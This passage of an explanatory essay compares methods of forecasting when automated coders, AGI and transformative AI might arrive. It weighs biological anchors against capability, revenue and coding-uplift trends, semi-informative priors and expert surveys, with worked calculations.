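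Neither her January forecasts nor her March revision mentions the biological anchors. Her November argument still uses effective compute, but it starts from the pace of progress measured at Anthropic instead of an estimate of the brain's computation.

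## How much weight each method deserves

In 2022 a commenter on Cotra's update advised forecasters to treat the anchors as a loose prior and update on machine learning progress. Forecasters who do this will give the anchors less weight as evidence arrives. How much less depends on how uncertain each source is, and a short calculation gives a rough answer.

### Combining two estimates of the requirement

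The anchors and an extended capability trend each give an estimate of the compute requirement. Suppose that each estimate is a normal distribution (a bell curve) over the logarithm of the requirement. Call the brain's uncertainty σ_b and the trend's uncertainty σ_t, both in orders of magnitude. If their errors are independent, the most accurate combination is a weighted average in which the brain's share is

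share = (1/σ_b²) / (1/σ_b² + 1/σ_t²)

The numbers in the table are illustrative. They assume that σ_b is three orders of magnitude, the brain-based estimate is Cotra's median of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, and the trend-based estimate is 10³¹ FLOP, which is an invented figure. The last two columns show how much later the combined date is than the date from the trend alone. One uses the recent growth in effective compute, a factor of 10.7 a year, and the other uses Cotra's assumed factor of 2.5.

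| σ_t (orders of magnitude) | Brain's share | Combined estimate (FLOP) | Delay at 10.7 a year | Delay at 2.5 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2.2 × 10³¹ | 4 months | 10 months |
| 2 | 31% | 1.2 × 10³² | 1 year | 2.7 years |
| 3 | 50% | 5.5 × 10³² | 1.7 years | 4.4 years |

Each method's weight is inversely proportional to the square of its uncertainty, so a trend estimate three times as precise as the biological anchors gets nine times the weight. Even giving the anchors half the weight delays the forecast date by less than two years while effective compute is growing quickly.

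A σ_b of three gives the anchors slightly too much weight. Under Cotra's weights, the medians of her six anchors have a standard deviation of about three and a half orders of magnitude, even without the spread around each median.

Much of the uncertainty in the trend extrapolation is about which time horizon to target. A one-month horizon and a 125-year one are 10.5 doublings apart. At recent rates, each doubling takes about a third of an order of magnitude of effective compute, so the two targets are about 3.6 orders of magnitude apart. If a forecaster is 80% sure that the right target for an automated coder lies between them, σ_t is about 1.4 and the brain anchor would get 18% of the weight. A forecast of transformative AI must also cover the step from an automated coder to transformative AI. If that step adds an independent error of 1.5 orders of magnitude, σ_t rises to about two and the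 brain anchor's weight to about a third.

### What the formula leaves out

Developers have already passed the lowest compute requirements in the brain-based estimate without producing transformative AI. Ruling those out raises the estimate, but not by much. If the estimate has a median of 10³¹ FLOP and a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude, passing 10²⁷ rules out the lowest 9% and raises the median by a third of an order of magnitude. Passing 10²⁹, roughly where effective compute stands in 2026, raises it by one order of magnitude in total, and passing 10³¹ would raise it by two.

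The remaining distance still shrinks as developers advance, from 4.3 orders of magnitude after they pass 10²⁷ FLOP to three after 10²⁹ and two after 10³¹. A sharp cut-off also overstates the evidence, because developers may need several years to turn enough computation into a working system. With Cotra's own median of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, passing 10²⁹ removes only about 3% of the distribution and hardly changes the answer.

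The formula also assumes independent errors, but dates from the two methods usually share one forecast of effective compute. Suppose each date has a standard error of five years. Averaging them reduces the error to 3.5 years if the errors are independent, but only to 4.7 years if they have a correlation of 0.8. It is better to combine the estimates of the requirement and then convert the result to a date. Some overlap remains even then, because the AI Futures Model uses past growth in effective compute to estimate how much effective compute each doubling of the time horizon requires.

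Finally, σ_t applies only if the trend continues. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the trend breaks before it reaches the requirement, leaving the forecaster with only the anchors. With the numbers in the table's first row, this raises the median requirement by only 0.2 orders of magnitude, but it raises the chance that the requirement exceeds 10³⁶ FLOP from almost nothing to about 6%. If growth in effective compute slowed to Cotra's rate in 2030, developers would not reach 10³⁶ FLOP until about 2037. The anchors therefore have little effect on the middle of a forecast but can account for most of its late tail.

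### Extrapolating revenue

AI companies' revenue is another trend, and it is easier to measure than time horizons. Customers' willingness to pay is also some evidence that AI is useful outside a test. In December 2025, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* put the revenue of the leading AI companies at about $20 billion a year, growing by a factor of 4.1 annually. At that rate, revenue would grow 5,000-fold in six years, reaching $100 trillion, most of the world economy, around the end of 2031.

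The date that a revenue extrapolation gives depends heavily on the company and period chosen. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue reached $47 billion in May, after growing for five and a half months at a rate equivalent to 85-fold a year. If that rate continued, Anthropic's revenue would match the world's current output by early 2028. Wiblin doesn't expect this, and the AI Futures Project notes that every earlier technology sector that grew quickly eventually levelled off.

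Nobody knows what revenue would indicate AGI either. Revenue depends on prices, competition, and how much computation a company uses to serve customers instead of for research. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project tried to account for some of this by relating revenue to Epoch AI's Capabilities Index instead of to time. Revenue had grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the index. The group still had to guess how much the leading company would be earning when it achieved an automated coder.

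### Extrapolating coding uplift

The group now prefers *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading AI companies. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, assume that uplift minus one grows exponentially. They subtract one because an AI that gives no help has an uplift of one. The date of an automated coder is then

date = today + doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1))

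Kokotajlo's median estimates are a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. Reaching the required uplift takes 4.25 doublings (the base-2 logarithm of 19), or about 21 months, so these estimates put the automated coder in May 2028.

The choice of target matters less with this method. The group's full model implies an uplift of 32 at the same milestone, and using that target would delay the date by only three and a half months. The present value matters much more, since the date would be spring 2030 if uplift had been 1.04 in August 2026 and autumn 2027 if it had been 4.

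METR (2026) reported on how long open-source developers took to finish tasks with and without AI. In early 2025, AI made them 19% slower. In a later study, tasks took returning developers 18% less time with AI (an uplift of about 1.2) and new recruits 4% less (an uplift of 1.04), though both confidence intervals included zero effect. METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger, because developers who expected AI to help were less likely to join an experiment in which they might have to work without it.

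The higher figure is the average from a survey of Anthropic's employees in April 2026. Their estimates of uplift had risen from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so uplift minus one had doubled about every two months. Kokotajlo used a slower rate because one unusually strong model had inflated the recent figures and because colleagues he respects thought progress was slower. If employees always exaggerate by the same factor, the growth rate is more reliable than the level, but they may exaggerate more as enthusiasm grows.

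A third source is the amount of code Anthropic produces. Its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026) infers that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output, assuming each line was as good and as concise as before, but others at METR disagree. His estimate is compatible with Kokotajlo's figure of 2, but extra code is a poor measure of research if AI writes longer programs or people are coding things they would previously have skipped.

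### Counting years without AGI

Tom Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), written for Open Philanthropy, proposes a method that uses no measurements of AI. It treats each year since the field was founded in 1956 as a trial that could have produced AGI. Davidson defines AGI as AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person at no greater cost. Each year without AGI slightly lowers the estimated chance of achieving it the next year.

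If the first year had a chance of 1/N, the chance of success in the next k years after m failures is

k / (N + m + k − 1)

Davidson's central value for N is 300. With that value, after 70 years without AGI, the chance of getting it in the 24 years to 2050 is 24/393, or about 6%. His overall estimates are higher, about 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100, because he also considers versions in which growth in research effort or computation counts as more trials per year.

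This method is a reasonable starting point for someone who knows only that people have tried and failed to build advanced AI. It shouldn't carry much weight for someone who has seen an AI complete a week's software work, because the simple version produces the same forecast regardless of what AI can already do. It remains useful as a fallback for a forecaster who doubts every other model.

### The methods compared

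The dates below refer to different events, so a reader shouldn't average them.

| Method | What it measures | What it assumes | Latest date | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain-based compute | Computation done by brains or evolution | AI needs a related amount; effective compute keeps growing | Cotra's median requirement: 2031 at recent growth. AGI in GATE: 2034 | Converting brain activity into training compute |
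| Capability trends | Length of software tasks that AI completes | The trend continues to a horizon the forecaster can name | Automated coder: mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) or mid-2030 (Lifland), April 2026 | Unknown target; narrow range of work |
| Revenue | Sales of AI companies | Sales keep growing and reflect capability | $100 trillion a year: end of 2031 | Growth rates change quickly; unknown target |
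| Coding uplift | How much AI speeds up engineers | Uplift minus one grows exponentially | Automated coder: May 2028 with Kokotajlo's settings | Present uplift is poorly known |
| Expert panels | Informed opinion | Experts know enough for their errors to cancel | AGI: 2050, if it arrives before 2100 | Answers vary with the wording |
| Semi-informative priors | Years of research without AGI | Past failures are a guide to future chances | AGI: 8% by 2036, 20% by 2100 | Ignores what AI can do |

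### How the AI Futures Project weighs them

In April 2026 the AI Futures Project still relied mainly on METR's time horizon. It also gave a little weight to researchers at AI companies who expected automated research soon. It reasoned that if nobody at those companies expected an automated coder by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt that one would arrive by then, so the fact that some do expect one is weak evidence that it will.

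By August the group had three ways to estimate the compute an automated coder requires: time horizon, revenue and coding uplift. None of them is based on the brain. Each author chose weights for the three. They gave uplift the most weight because its target is less uncertain and its growth looks closer to a plain exponential. The group considers time horizon easier to measure than uplift, and more direct evidence about coding than revenue is.

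The authors then adjusted the model's results by judgement. Their August forecasts for an automated coder assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

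The three agree closely on the earliest plausible date but differ by 40 years on the latest. Halstead's model gave 70% by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was too confident and cut the figures to 60% and 80%. Lifland had made a similar adjustment in December 2025, when he moved his 90% date from 2062 to 2085. Both in effect give weight to a vague prior in case the trend is misleading, though neither bases that prior on the brain.

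Kokotajlo became more confident because all three methods gave similar dates. He had guessed the inputs before calculating the results, so he had not deliberately tuned them to agree. But he chose all the inputs himself, and all three methods use the same model of how effective compute grows. The authors acknowledge that they may have unconsciously leaned towards their existing views, and Lifland saw results from the simple uplift model before he set his own values.

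The agreement served as a guide to the date for less than three months. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimates from METR's November findings on Anthropic that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI. Even under Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in August, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4%.

All the authors now expect a *superhuman AI researcher* in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They define this as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. Their separate calculations give these dates for it:

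| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| August model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Extending the growth in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in uplift per point on the Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures for how much research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extending employees' estimates of their own speed-up | Mid-2028 |

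These dates support each other less than they seem to, because most of the new evidence comes from Anthropic. The earliest date needs the most caution. To get it, the group kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate, a set that had a very low probability in the model. If an error in the model made that estimate look unlikely, the remaining futures may be wrong too. When the group also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the forecast moved later.

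METR's estimate is imprecise, and Infobae reports that the true acceleration could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. If it were 1.3 and AI caused 80% of it, as METR guesses, AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of only about 1.24. METR saw nothing likely to halt progress in the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident about that, and its understanding of the possible obstacles changed several times during the work. The report is good evidence that the August forecasts underestimated AI's contribution to research, but weaker evidence for a particular month in 2027.

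### Why an expert panel gives 2050

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts and experienced forecasters in April and May 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median AGI date of 2050 among the experts and 2047 among the "superforecasters", people with strong records of prediction. These dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, for which the panel's median probability was 80%. If we treat the experts' answers as a single forecast, the chance of AGI by 2050 is 40% (half of 80%), so the unconditional median is later than 2050.

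Much of the gap between 2050 and the AI Futures Project's dates comes from differences in the milestone being forecast. The panel's definition requires AI to be better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, so the date depends on the hardest one to automate. An automated coder has to master only one kind of work, and a company might have such a coder years before AI could replace its lawyers and managers.

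The AI Futures Project's closer equivalent is *top-expert-dominating AI*, meaning AI that is better than the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This sets a higher standard of skill than the panel's definition but leaves more room for exceptions. In November the group's authors gave it a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. The remaining differences in definition probably can't explain a two-decade gap between the forecasts.

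The group also assumes that nobody slows development, while anyone forecasting what will actually happen has to consider regulation, war and shortages. A panellist who doubts that automated research will speed up progress as much as the group expects will give a much later date from the same benchmark results. Panellists may also reason from earlier technologies that took decades to spread. Most of them answered before the group had its strongest evidence of acceleration.

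Surveys deserve some weight because they draw on many people who don't all share one model's mistakes, but they are a poor source of exact dates. A 2023 survey of AI academics, cited in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, gave a median of 2047 or 2116 depending on the definition of AGI. Its results also changed a good deal depending on whether respondents gave a probability for a fixed year or a year for a fixed probability. People with settled views should not be so sensitive to the wording of the question. The disagreement between the panel and the group is a better reason to give a forecast a long tail than to put its median halfway between theirs.

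### Where the anchors could still change an answer

Biological anchors add almost nothing to a forecast of whether an automated coder could arrive before 2030. They estimate the compute needed to train a more general kind of AI, while measurements of AI coding ability are direct evidence.

Biological anchors no longer give much reason to think that transformative AI is more than a few years away. Wiblin quotes Paul Christiano's judgement in March 2026 that we "no longer have strong quantitative indicators that transformative AI isn't coming soon". In 2020 the cost of meeting Cotra's median compute requirement was such an indicator, but developers could meet that requirement in the early 2030s if growth continues at its recent rate.

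The anchors matter more for late dates. Wiblin thinks fully automated AI research in 2028 is plausible but sees a real chance of a slower path lasting into the mid-2030s, partly because training on tasks with automatic checks may not improve performance on messier work. He describes a café in Stockholm that Andon Labs put under an AI manager. The AI hired two baristas and arranged an electricity supply, but it also ordered 120 eggs, which the café couldn't cook. In two months the café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000. Many cafés run by people also fail, and AI has improved at this kind of work, but Wiblin knows of no measurement of whether the gap between messy tasks and automatically checked ones is closing.

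If the gap doesn't close, developers may have to train models directly on projects that take months to show a result. This is Cotra's long-horizon case, and developers would reach its median training compute requirement in about 2042 if compute growth slowed in 2030. The trend in software tasks provides no comparable estimate, so a forecaster who gives this case a 20% probability can use the anchor to decide how far the tail of the forecast should extend.

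Wiblin also suggests that AI might automate research without speeding it up much, because experiments would still need compute. Effective compute would then grow more slowly than the group's model implies, and the choice of anchor would matter more.

If time horizons stopped growing in 2028, a forecaster would be less sure what the earlier measurements implied about transformative AI. In the illustrative table, raising σ_t from one to three to reflect this increases the brain-based estimate's weight from 10% to 50%. If effective compute also slowed to Cotra's rate, the delay from including that estimate would grow from four months to more than four years. This assumes the trend didn't stall because of a limit of deep learning itself, which would undermine the neural-network anchors too.

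A change of paradigm could move the date in either direction. If AGI needs an idea that nobody has yet had, extending current trends will give dates that are too early. But the largest training runs already use more computation than a brain does in a lifetime. If researchers found a learning method as efficient as the brain's, they would not have to wait for more computation, and AGI might arrive with little sign of it in the measured trend.
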